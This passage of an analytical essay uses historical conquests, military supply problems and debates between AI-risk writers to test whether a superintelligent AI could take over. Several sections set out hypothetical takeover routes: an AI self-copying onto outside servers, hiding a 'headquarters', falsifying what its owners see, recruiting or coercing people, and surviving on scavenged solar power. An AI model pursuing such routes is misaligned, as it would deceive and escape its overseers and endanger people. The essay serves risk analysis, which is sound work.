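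Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played the Spaniards off against one another and won. On Hassig's account, Maxixcatl of Tlaxcala did something like this at first. He was losing influence to a rival family that controlled the Tlaxcalan army, and he backed peace with Cortés, which made the rival general look ineffective. The Tlaxcalans then probably steered Cortés to Cholula, which was not on his route. Cholula was a former Tlaxcalan ally that had recently gone over to the Aztecs. The Spaniards massacred its nobles and installed a new ruler, and the city returned to the Tlaxcalan side. Within about two months Maxixcatl had recovered his position at home and abroad, largely with Spanish weapons.

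The Tlaxcalans judged the immediate bargain well but did not foresee what would follow. Carballo explains that a victorious city in central Mexico usually taxed its subjects and left their politics and religion alone. The Spaniards were starting to impose direct rule, which nobody there had reason to expect. This weakens the case for Spanish cunning but does little to weaken Kokotajlo's main conclusion. A newcomer may not need to outwit its allies at every step if they are reasoning correctly from experience that doesn't apply to the newcomer.

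The same goes for political division. Cortés used an existing hatred of Aztec tribute, and Pizarro used an Inca civil war that he had not started. Finding and using these divisions took skill, but even a brilliant diplomat would have had far less to exploit in a contented and united empire.

### Experience

Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' cunning to practice. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had been building forts around Africa for generations. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before leaving for Peru. The Incas had never heard of the Aztecs' fate, and Atahualpa's followers walked into the ambush unarmed.

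Experience is a form of information, so these conquests do not show the effect of cognitive superiority alone. An equally clever Inca who knew what had happened to Moctezuma would probably have kept Pizarro at a distance. Kokotajlo acknowledges that no AI will have practised taking over a world. He suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this, which is possible, but these conquests provide no evidence of it.

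### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo also anticipated the objection that he had picked only winners. He replied that three conquerors from the same corner of Europe had succeeded within about thirty years, and that the Americas had no other empires as large that someone else could have failed to conquer. When someone at his talk asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered about, found little and starved.

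Some of those parties were as well equipped as Cortés. In 1528 Narváez, by then free again, landed in Florida and marched inland with about 300 men and 40 horses, after sending his ships to look for a harbour. Each man carried two pounds of biscuit and half a pound of bacon, roughly a day's food. For two weeks they met almost nobody. The Apalachee, farmers in the north of Florida, had maize, but they did not feed the Spaniards and attacked them from the woods. Narváez's men never found the ships. They ate their horses, built boats and tried to follow the coast to Mexico. Most drowned or starved, and only four reached Mexico, eight years after the landing.

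Narváez's failure might be put down to his poor command, but Hernando de Soto's is harder to dismiss. De Soto had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca and had grown rich in Peru. In 1539 he landed in Florida with about 600 men and more than 200 horses, a stronger force than Cortés had started with. He used the method he had learned, seizing chiefs and making their people hand over maize and porters, and this kept his army moving for years across the south-east of today's United States. But each chief controlled only a small territory, and the next one had no reason to obey a captive neighbour. De Soto found no capital, treasury or tax system to take over. He died in 1542, and about half his men eventually reached Mexico.

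A critic in the discussion of Kokotajlo's predictions makes the same point about the Maya, who were already divided into many small states and resisted the Spaniards far longer than the Aztecs did. The last independent Maya kingdom fell in 1697. Some division helps an invader find allies, but an invader has little to capture in a country with no centre.

Cortés's two attempts on Tenochtitlan allow the closest comparison. In June 1520 he lost with about 1,300 Spaniards and 2,000 Tlaxcalans inside the city. A year later he won with 400 fewer Spaniards, but with tens of thousands of allies, thirteen warships and control of the surrounding towns. The number of Spaniards clearly doesn't explain the victory, and allies explain only part of it, because smallpox had struck between the two attempts.

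### When borrowed resources can replace a supply line

The successes and failures suggest several conditions for conquest with other people's resources. A surplus has to be within reach, such as the maize of Tlaxcala or the Inca storehouses. Someone has to be able to direct it, which is why an empire with tribute collectors and porters was easier to exploit than scattered villages. The people in charge must be willing to help or, like Atahualpa, unable to refuse. The newcomer usually needs to offer them something they can't get elsewhere. Finally, whatever the newcomer can't get locally has to be small or light enough to bring along. Horses and gunpowder could be brought, but the petrol and shells of a twentieth-century army could not have been.

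Where these conditions hold, they support premise 3, that an agent can quickly get the means it lacks. Cortés acquired an army, a labour force and a fleet in about two years. The modern world has plenty of surplus and many institutions that could direct it, so an AI able to hire, persuade or deceive people might meet the conditions more easily than he did.

### Keeping control afterwards

It is less clear why the Spaniards kept control. When Tenochtitlan fell, their allies outnumbered them by dozens to one and could probably have destroyed them. The allies didn't do so partly because they were no more united with each other than with the Spaniards. Tlaxcala also did fairly well out of the alliance, and for the rest of the century it pressed its claim to semi-autonomy as a recognised "Indian Republic". Elsewhere the Spaniards mostly left local rulers in place and took over the existing tribute,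 so for many people only the overlord changed. Even so, conquering the rest of what became New Spain took them the remainder of the century.

Commenters on Kokotajlo's talk disagreed about whether a newly conquered region helps the conqueror make further conquests. One thought that such a region ties down troops for about a generation. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés had sent largely native armies against neighbouring states straight after his victory. The commenter then asked why, if each conquest makes the next one easier, nobody has conquered the world. Kokotajlo replied that distance, language and fading loyalty make a large empire steadily harder to hold together.

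He also usefully proposed counting a conquest as complete once the conquered have no realistic chance of throwing the invader out. By that standard, Cortés did not control Tenochtitlan in early 1520, although he held the emperor prisoner, and Pizarro did not yet control Peru when he took Cuzco in 1533. In both countries, ships kept bringing Spaniards while epidemics reduced the population that might have expelled them. The Spaniards won their first victories with borrowed resources, but they then had decades of reinforcement from home to make those victories permanent.

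## What these cases can show about a much larger gap

All these campaigns were fought between humans. Dupuy estimated that even the German army's large advantage over the Soviets made each German soldier worth only two and a half Soviet soldiers, and a superintelligence might exceed humans by far more than that. These are also the campaigns that became famous, so they may give a false impression of how often supply defeats talent.

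### Which campaigns people remember

Able commanders attempt more than mediocre ones. Suppose an ordinary general can keep an army supplied for 300 km and stops at 250, while a gifted general can manage 600 km and tries for 700. Only the gifted general's army runs out of food, although it gets more than twice as far. Anyone who counts only failures will conclude that talent doesn't protect against bad supply, or even makes it worse. Alexander had already reached India when he marched into the Gedrosian desert, and Napoleon reached Moscow despite his supply problems.

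Good supply also attracts fewer historians than bad supply. Most military books mention supply but rarely explore it, according to the publisher of van Creveld's *Supplying War*, which had a commercial interest in saying so. The Soviet armies that fought their way to Berlin are a better example. *The Logistics of the Combined-Arms Army* describes an almost total lack of published work on their supply services. One Soviet writer who did cover the subject used the word "horse" only once, and compared the rifle division of 1941 with the most motorised version of 1945, skipping almost everything in between.

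Selection can flatter brilliance too, since everyone has heard of Cortés and hardly anyone has heard of the expeditions that starved.

These biases undermine any estimate of how often supply defeats skill. They affect the arithmetic of supply much less, because a fleet of lorries delivers less per day at 800 km than at 100 km whether or not anyone writes about the campaign. The campaigns are therefore better evidence of how a limit works than of how often it decides a war.

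### The same army in France and the Soviet Union

Germany defeated France in 1940 but failed in the Soviet Union a year later, with much the same army and many of the same commanders. Roos (2026), in *5 Reasons Why Hitler's Operation Barbarossa Failed*, puts the advance of 1940 at about 300 miles in six weeks, and Moscow was twice as far away. The two campaigns are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, although they differed in much besides distance.

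| | France, 1940 | Soviet Union, 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| German forces | 3.3 million troops, about 2,400 tanks | More than 3 million troops, about 3,400 tanks |
| Distance | About 300 miles | About 600 miles to Moscow |
| Roads and railways | Paved roads and a dense railway network | Mostly unpaved roads, fewer railways, wrecked locomotive depots |
| Opponent | 135 Allied divisions, with few in reserve | About 200 divisions expected, 360 counted by August |
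| Industry | Much of it in the north, in the path of the attack | Much of it far to the east, or on its way there |

Germany did not owe its victory in France to better transport. The historian Adam Tooze points out in *Germany's new form of war*, an interview with Laurence Rees, that the British force was fully motorised and the German army was not. The Germans were astonished by the number of lorries the British left behind at Dunkirk. A shortage of lorries did not matter much over 300 miles of good road.

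More careful planning doesn't explain Germany's victory in France either. The historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, whom Weapons and Warfare quotes, called the French campaign "an improvised but successful Blitzkrieg" and the Russian one planned but unsuccessful. The decisive moment in France came on 14 May, when the tank general Heinz Guderian turned west the day after crossing the river Meuse and drew the rest of the army after him. For a while the high command lost control of the battle. Napoleon also prepared far more for his failed campaign of 1812 than for his successful one of 1805. The preparation probably didn't do any harm. Leaders prepare more for harder campaigns, which are also more likely to fail.

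Under an early German plan, the army would destroy 240 Soviet divisions and leave only 60. By one count it did destroy 248, but the Soviets had mobilised so many more that about 220 remained. The German army had therefore done roughly what its planners asked, but they had misjudged how fast the Soviets could replace their losses.

Distance, roads, reserves and industry all changed at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The comparison shows that the same level of skill can bring complete victory in one place and disaster in another. Skill hardly changed, so the comparison can't show what more of it would have achieved. The convoys and the lorry routes of 1944 are better evidence of that, since people there improved their methods while using much the same equipment.

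### Would a smarter agent have stayed at home?

A sufficiently intelligent agent might never have invaded Russia or entered Gedrosia. This is a fair objection, and it accounts for the failures that were blunders.

But people of ordinary ability had seen some of these disasters coming. An early German war game indicated that unless Germany destroyed the Red Army and took Moscow within months, it would face a long war it could not sustain. In January 1941 Field Marshal Fedor von Bock, who was to lead the attack on Moscow, got Halder to concede that the Red Army might escape beyond the Dnieper and Dvina rivers. That line was about 500 km from the frontier, as far as the planners thought lorries could support the advance. Hitler went ahead with the invasion anyway. A government could also ignore the advice of a brilliant AI, though an AI acting for itself would have nobody to overrule it.

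The objection is also weaker than it seems, because an agent that declines an impossible campaign avoids a defeat but doesn't get what the campaign was for. In 1941 Germany had only about a ninth of the working lorries it needed to supply its advance into the Soviet Union by road. With better judgment, it would have called off the invasion or built the lorries first. But calling off the invasion would not have won it Moscow, and the Soviet Union would have kept rearming while Germany built lorries.

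Jonathan Trigg, a writer on the war whom Roos interviewed, is convinced that Germany could easily have won if it had offered the Soviet people an alternative to Stalin. "Easily" is hard to believe, but by late 1942 about one in ten fighters in the German army on the Eastern Front was a locally recruited auxiliary, despite the way Germany treated the population. Cortés got the same kind of help from Tlaxcala. To get more of it, though, Hitler would have had to give up the purpose of the war, which was to clear the land for German colonists.

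So the objection works if a smarter agent could find another campaign that it could supply. Such a campaign sometimes exists, depending on what lies within reach and how long opponents leave the agent alone (premises 3 and 4). Intelligence helps the agent search for one, but avoiding a mistake does not give it more transport.

### Cats, emus and rabbits

People have never fought anyone much cleverer than themselves, but they have plenty of experience with less intelligent animals. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski drew on that experience to argue against Bostrom in a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). Stephen Hawking was far more intelligent than a cat, Cegłowski said, but he couldn't get a cat into its carrier if it didn't want to go. An AI on a server would also have no body and would have to persuade people to do things. Albert Einstein, who was able-bodied, could have grabbed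 the cat, but he would have been relying on strength rather than intelligence, and the cat might have resisted successfully.

Matthew Gray replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He argued that an AI that needed a cat in a carrier could hire someone online to put it there, and that people are easier to influence than cats because they respond to arguments, money and blackmail.

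Cegłowski also worried that a mind far above ours might understand us no better than we understand cats. That worry looks weaker now than it did in 2016. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues observe in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that training on human data seems to produce models that can reason with human concepts, at least to some degree.

Cegłowski's emu example is more interesting because the humans had weapons. In 1932 the Australian army sent a major, a sergeant and a gunner, with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds, to cull about 20,000 emus that were eating the wheat in Western Australia. They mounted one gun on a lorry, but it couldn't catch the birds, and the ride was too rough for the gunner to fire. The major reported 986 confirmed kills, but the birds scattered and most got away. Cegłowski presents this as a defeat for groups of humans "using all their wiles and technology", which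 overstates how much the army committed.

Western Australia then kept paying a bounty for dead emus, and in six months of 1934 people claimed 57,034 bounties, more than fifty times the army's total. This supports Gray's reply to the emu example, that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. Gray noted that humans once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. The bounty also worked much as Gray's AI would, by paying people who were already there.

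Humans have a less impressive record against rabbits. Australians shot them, destroyed their warrens and built a fence from 1901 to 1907, all with limited success. In 1950 the government released the myxoma virus, which killed most of the rabbits within a few years, but the survivors became more resistant and rabbits are still a serious pest. Humans took half a century to find an effective weapon, even though rabbits could not plan against their efforts.

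In both cases the humans also had farms, laboratories and a government behind them. A newly built AI would be in the opposite position, because humans would control almost all the industry. Cegłowski said that if Intel's best chip designers were alone on a desert island, they would need centuries to start making microchips again. Gray answered that a server farm would be less like one genius than like whole villages of Einsteins, each instantly learning whatever another had discovered. His answer addresses the designers' isolation but not the island's lack of a chip factory.

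### How wide the gap could become

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, say a superintelligence would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do the work perhaps ten times faster. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of expert work in one year, a greater advantage than any general in history had over the opposing staff.

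This is a definition, not a forecast, but the paper gives reasons to think such a gap is possible. Digital systems can copy themselves with all their experience, pool what each copy learns and run faster on better hardware. Gray had made a similar calculation for medicine. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 20 years has about 100,000 consultations, roughly as many as Britain's National Health Service (NHS) handles in 3.6 hours. A system trained on a year of NHS records would have about 50,000 years of medical experience. Practice also helped the conquistadors, but an AI could not learn from records of earlier AI takeovers because there are none.

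We can't tell from human campaigns what a much larger gap in ability would do. Suppose that a general who is twice as good can take the same army 1.5 times as far. If every further doubling of ability multiplies the distance by 1.5 again, an agent about a thousand times as good (ten doublings) could take the army 58 times as far. If each doubling instead adds the same distance as the first, the agent could take it six times as far. If the lorries can't support anyone beyond twice the original distance, the agent can't take the army further than that, however good it is. Human commanders differ too little in ability for us to tell which of these possibilities is right. It is also unclear what "a thousand times as good" would mean. Cegłowski complained that nobody can define general intelligence well enough to know whether it can keep increasing.

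Some research supports those who, like Luuk, expect diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They argue that this matters less if the researchers are software. They estimate that *effective compute*, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the programs, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same money would pay for 18 times as many AI researchers after a little over a year.

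AI might also struggle to form ideas that people have never had. The same paper considers a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton, and such a model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. But AI has already produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow and moved a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Work of this kind shows no sign that the returns to intelligence stop at the human level.

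Such work does not require moving supplies. Where supplies do matter, Genewein and colleagues are more cautious. They call superintelligence "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because building things takes time and energy, and no measurement is perfect. They add that we can rarely tell from these limits whether a particular feat is possible. No computer can search every line of play in chess, for example, but programs play superbly without doing so.

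The evidence from the campaigns fits both views, depending on whether the agent is improving an old method or finding a new one. Once a fleet has little slack left, even an infinitely clever dispatcher can add little. But people got the better of rats by finding new methods, not by using old ones more efficiently. A far more intelligent agent would have its greatest advantage in finding methods that nobody else had thought of. It could use them quickly only if they relied on things that already existed; railways, for example, were far better than wagons but took decades to build.

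### Dominance without territory

Napoleon and Hitler wanted to defeat armies and take land, which an AI might not need to do. Gray pointed out that someone with only an internet connection can trade shares, hire staff, telephone people and rent computers. An AI could also copy itself onto those computers. Pimpale's definition of a decisive strategic advantage doesn't require conquest at the start.

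Distance does little to limit an AI that spreads through data centres and works through employees. A model that fills a terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at a gigabit per second, whether to the next building or to another continent. In Boulding's terms, software loses almost no strength per mile. The marches to Moscow are therefore poor evidence about such an AI. The missile factories are better evidence, because an AI that needs more chips or robots also has to wait for someone to make them.

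However, an AI that avoids conquest depends on other people's property and cooperation. Banks can freeze its accounts, staff can resign, and the owner of a data centre can cut the power. Cortés at first ruled Tenochtitlan without conquering it, and lost it once the inhabitants stopped cooperating. An AI can reduce these risks by hiding, spreading its copies around or making itself too useful to lose. At some point it would still have to deal with governments that refuse to stop their own AI research, some of which have nuclear weapons.

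## What an AI would need from the physical world

An AI needs electricity, cooling and spare parts wherever its chips are, just as an army needs food, fuel and ammunition wherever it goes. Its software can cross an ocean in hours, but it can run only on suitable chips that someone has already installed, connected to power and left accessible to it. An AI that copies itself around the world therefore depends on the infrastructure it finds, as an army living off the land depends on local supplies.

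Some of these supplies run out much sooner than an army's. Soldiers can fight for days while hungry, but a data centre that loses mains power typically has batteries for a few minutes and diesel for a day or two, and its chips overheat within minutes if the cooling stops. The chips themselves last for years, so an AI could keep running through a long halt in chip production, although it couldn't grow much. People do almost all the work of providing these supplies. They run the power stations, drive the diesel lorries, swap failed parts, and dig up and refine the materials for new ones.

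A hostile AI would need different resources depending on whether it tried to destroy human industry, control it or replace it. Destroying it would take the fewest supplies but would cut off the AI's own electricity. Controlling it would require the cooperation of a great many people but hardly any robots. Replacing it would require mines, factories, power stations and enough robots to run them all. Writers who disagree about how easily an AI could take over often assume it would have different aims.

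### Replacing human industry

*Self-sufficient AI* (2026), by METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, defines AI as self-sufficient if it is connected to enough machines and industry to maintain and expand itself without human labour. Such an AI population could go on copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

Such a population of AIs would need robots to repair its power lines, power stations and data centres. It could grow at first by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. To grow further, it would need the robots to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power stations.

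Meeting the standard depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI that knows how to run a power station isn't self-sufficient while humans still run the power stations. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that this would delay self-sufficiency by more than a couple of years, because AI companies are already automating as much of their own work as they can and could take over the work of suppliers that lag behind. She thinks self-sufficient AI could arrive within five years, and is more likely than not to arrive within ten.

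A later piece in Planned Obsolescence divides the path into stages. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce at least some output without people. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would slow it down more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output. Farming hasn't reached even adequacy. Tractors have multiplied harvests, but there would be no harvest if nobody did any farm work.

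Cotra thinks AI research is already close to adequacy. She expects automated research to produce AI that learns physical skills from very little data. Automating the production of chips and power would then "mainly be a matter of rolling out AI to enough places" and making enough robots. Premise 3 says that an AI can quickly get the means it lacks, and most of the problem for that premise is how quickly this deployment and robot production can happen.

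### Hands, repairs and know-how

Cotra debated her forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robots, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview by Clara Collier. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but these aren't very useful yet. Cotra mainly blames their software. If that's right, better AI could soon make the existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Robots can dance, which involves fairly simple physics, but they have trouble picking something up without crushing it, and no robot hand matches the human hand's sense of touch. Collier suggested that robots might make up for this with other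 sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar because their cameras can't do everything an eye can. Lee allowed that clumsy hands might be good enough if the robots were cheap and reliable, perhaps after people had fitted existing machines with bigger knobs.

Repair may be the harder problem. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Suppose that a robot works for $L$ days between breakdowns, and that each repair, including making the parts, takes $w$ days of robot work. The share of all robot work that goes into repairs is then

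$$\frac{w}{L}$$

Robots that repair each other spend part of their work on repairs, much as wagon horses ate part of every load they hauled. If each robot breaks down every seven days and a repair takes two days of robot work, repairs use up 29 percent of their work. If a repair takes seven days, they have no time for anything else. With one breakdown a year, a two-day repair uses only about half a percent.

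This share is the same for a thousand robots as for a billion, but a thousand robots can use spare parts from human factories. That fits Lee's remark that an AI could put up with weekly breakdowns if it needed only a thousand robots.

Lee thinks an AI would need 100 million or a billion robots to replace people, and he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get there from a prototype with all the necessary abilities. He bases this partly on his own mistaken prediction about Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. Six years before the interview, he saw them bringing people lunch at a university. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

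Cotra asked whether Lee would extrapolate from a clear trend, such as production doubling every year. Even at that rate, an industry making 10,000 robots a year would take about 13 years to reach 100 million a year. A ten-year forecast therefore has to assume faster doubling, fewer robots or a different technology. Cotra allows that superintelligent AI might design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, but Lee thinks these might take decades to develop.

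The Starship example is weaker evidence than it seems, because delivery robots have to compete with people who will deliver food for modest pay. An AI in a world without people would have no human couriers to use instead, so it could use robots that no business would buy. But somebody has to build the first few million robots while people are still around, and companies will do that only if the robots are profitable.

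Lee's other doubt concerns *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that skilled workers have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings keep a particular machine working properly. Cotra answered that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AI could also read the textbooks and work out the rest by trial and error.

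Lee wasn't sure that replacing workers would make a chip factory much faster. Collier pointed out that a shortage of trained people holds back new factories in the United States, so automating their skills would let companies build more factories, and Lee agreed that this would be profitable. The chip industry is a favourable case for Cotra, though, because it has so much money. When Collier asked about the thousands of simpler components where the incentive is weaker, Cotra's answer was general-purpose robots, which still need good hands and affordable repairs.

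### Destroying industry and rebuilding from scrap

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts that a new kind of AI, unlike today's language models, will go from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly. He guesses that a human-level version would need about as much hardware as one gaming computer. A commenter on the post objected that much of the estimated risk from AI assumes that superintelligence would make logistics trivial.

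The commenter accepted that an AI might eventually do so, with microscopic machines that could make whatever it needed on the spot. But developing them would take at least a year of real-world experiments. Until then, the AI would depend on its makers' data centres, and people would have time to restrain it or make a deal with it.

Byrnes replied that an AI wouldn't need such machines. Within days or weeks, it could earn or steal large sums, break into computers around the world, and get people to work for it by hiring, bribing, threatening or tricking them. Those people could start pandemics and prevent others from building rival AIs. If the electricity grid then failed, the AI could rebuild as long as it had a robot able to build more robots and one chip connected to a solar panel.

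Byrnes imagined that all humans had died, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. A commenter expected the chips, robots and panels to fail within weeks or months without modern industry, and thought that restarting robot production might take 300 to 3,000 years or more. Byrnes asked what exactly would break. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and well-kept chips may last decades. If one robot broke, the other could repair it. Each additional chip and panel the robots found would run another copy of the AI, and Byrnes thinks the world's big data centres hold hundreds of millions of suitable chips.

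The commenter answered that the grid would collapse within days, leaving the AI without power in two weeks at most. The comment cited two Reddit threads, one from a forum on surviving zombies. The claim is still plausible, because power stations need constant attention and many need fuel. But Byrnes had included solar panels so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. The commenter had missed this, and conceded that such an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

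Whether solar power would be enough depends on how much hardware the AI needs. A panel rated at 400 watts produces about 60 watts on average, allowing for nights and clouds. These are rough figures for three sizes of AI:

| The AI runs on | Power it uses | Panels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A gaming computer | 500 watts | 9 |
| A server with eight data-centre chips | 10 kilowatts | 170 |
| A large data centre | 100 megawatts | 1.7 million |

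If Byrnes is right that the AI could run on a gaming computer, the solar panels on one house's roof could power it. Running the computer through a 14-hour night takes 7 kilowatt-hours, about a tenth of what an electric car's battery holds. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but Byrnes is probably right that a resourceful engineer could rewire one. If the AI needs a large data centre, two robots collecting 20 panels a day would take more than 200 years to gather enough to power it, unless they first built many more robots. Byrnes therefore won the argument about the grid, but his scenario depends on a guess about how much hardware a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet would need.

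Power would also be easier to replace than chips. Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes a plan for a lunar industry that builds itself up over six generations of machines. It would make solar cells in the first generation but would not make all of its own electronics until the sixth. Its designers expected the process to take a few decades.

Byrnes suggests that an AI's factories could draw chip circuits with beams of electrons. The machines for this are far easier to build than today's best chip-making equipment but also far slower, so the AI would need warehouses covering square kilometres. No company would pay for that, but an AI with plenty of time might. In a separate discussion on LessWrong, a sceptic suspected that robots made from salvaged car parts would get less reliable and less precise with each generation, though nobody has tried it.

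The AI in this scenario has plenty of time only because everyone is dead. If even a few million people survived, two robots and a roof full of solar panels would be an easy target. Byrnes makes a reasonable case that an AI could outlive humanity with very few supplies, but the scavenging plan would not help it defeat people who can still fight. The plan assumes premise 4, that others cannot stop the AI in time.

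### Numbers instead of genius

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could overpower humanity without being much cleverer than people. It could simply become more numerous. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so the computers that trained the first human-level system could then run a huge number of copies. If training takes $C$ operations and one copy performs $f$ operations a second, those computers could run

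$$N = \frac{C}{f \times 31.5\ \text{million seconds}}$$

copies for a year. For example, $C = 10^{30}$ and $f = 10^{14}$ give about 320 million copies. Karnofsky's own estimate is several hundred million, more than a thousand times Google's workforce and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Each copy would need only the skills of a capable person working remotely. He compares them to a vast, skilled population on another planet that was trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

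Copies of an AI would start out on other people's computers. Karnofsky accepts that humans could attack or switch off the few places with most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies might rent it for them, or the AIs might use a company's own data centre and falsify what the company saw of their work.

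He thinks a fairly modest amount of property could house a huge population of copies, but they would be hard to hide because they would use so much electricity. Even at 100 watts each, a fifth of what a gaming computer uses, 320 million copies would need 32 gigawatts, roughly Britain's average consumption. A hidden site with 10 megawatts could run 100,000 copies, which would equal the workforce of a very large company but wouldn't rival humanity in numbers. Most of the copies would have to stay in data centres that their owners could find and switch off.

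James Fodor, in a critique of takeover scenarios by Karnofsky, Cotra and Yudkowsky, doubts that adding researchers would bring power as quickly as they suggest. The number of scientific papers published each year has risen more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, without any obvious acceleration in progress. New weapons also need materials, precise manufacturing and repeated tests; the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to full-scale production. A reader replied that AIs would think and communicate much faster than people, so their ideas would build up faster too. This is a good answer to the doubt about research, but it does little to resolve the delays in manufacturing.

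### Recruiting people

Fodor was also sceptical that an AI could recruit large numbers of people. Napoleon and other conquerors won followers through their presence, speeches and record of success, while an AI would have text, video and money. If it used a human figurehead, it would come to depend on that person.

Recent evidence weakens Fodor's doubts about persuasion, at least for short conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, elite debaters and professional fundraisers in almost 19,000 typed conversations. The people they tried to persuade rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. AI shifted these ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent hours preparing.

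In another of the experiments, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the fundraisers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI about 21 pence more.

The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

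But the effects faded. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the shift caused by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. Someone who rents a warehouse for an AI would have to stay loyal for longer and would risk much more than a pound. The participants were also volunteers in paid surveys, and their conversations lasted about 14 minutes.

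Even so, an AI could talk to millions of people at once, pay those who agreed to help, and stay in contact with them. It could probably recruit a small group of accomplices easily. Running an economy would be harder, and one of the more useful questions Cotra and Lee discussed is how many people that would take.

Lee and Cotra considered a weaker milestone than self-sufficiency, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what an AI tells them, without needing expertise of their own. Lee thought this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did most of the work. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are so scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 percent of its work,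 that person has to be in Chile, while other people are needed elsewhere to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors.

Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to work out the number and track it over time. If the number fell to a thousand, an AI could manage with a few willing defectors and some coercion. As long as it is in the tens of millions, the AI needs something close to a working economy, with wages, food and transport for everyone in it. Cortés had the use of such an economy in Mexico because his allies already ran one.

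### Handing over the keys

An AI may not need to recruit anyone if people choose to put it in charge. *Takeover Not Required*, a MIRI essay that does not necessarily reflect the institute's views, predicts that they will do so "willingly and enthusiastically". In 2016 Google used an AI from DeepMind to cut the energy used to cool its servers by 40 percent. Gains like this encourage people to give AI more to run, and the most capable system will tend to get the most work.

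The essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good AI. One checks every recommendation before it trades, while the other follows its AI blindly. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm makes many more trades and much more money, so cautious firms lose out to reckless ones.

Going back to working without AI also gets harder. If a hospital starts using AI and saves 200 patients a week instead of 100, removing the AI means letting 100 more people die each week. Even a brief shutdown can be hard to agree on. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the nation's power for two minutes in his honour. After an outcry over the cost and danger, President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute.

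The most plausible way for an AI to gain control of industry is for companies to hand it over, because the AI would then need neither robots of its own nor secret helpers. On a small scale, an AI already manages cooling in Google's data centres, part of the infrastructure that AI runs on. But share trading is an unusually favourable case for handing decisions to an AI, since a firm sees its results within days and mistakes mostly cost money. A company that runs an electricity grid has more to lose from one bad decision, so it has better reasons to keep people in charge.

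The handover would also move only as fast as companies and governments adopt new technology. It could give an AI the means it lacks, but not necessarily as quickly as premise 3 requires. Another commenter on Byrnes's post thought that supply problems ruled out most of the fastest takeovers, but still expected people to hand over control in the long run. This commenter suspected that getting permission for robot mines and factories would be quicker than inventing machines that need no supply chain.

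Until those robots could do all the work, an AI in charge of the world's power companies would depend on the crews who repair the lines. If it killed them, its data centres would soon lose power.

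## How fast experiments and factories could go

Nobody has yet built robots that can mend power lines and run chip factories. An AI that wanted to manage without people would have to design such robots, test them and make millions of them. Better thinking helps most with the design. Testing and manufacturing take time even when nobody makes a mistake, so they limit how soon an AI could get the means it lacks (premise 3).

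### Luuk's model of discovery

Hendrik Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, built a simple model of this limit in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). In the model, an agent has a pool of hypotheses, most of them useless, and can find out which ones work only by testing them. A more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses, but a test takes the same time whoever runs it.

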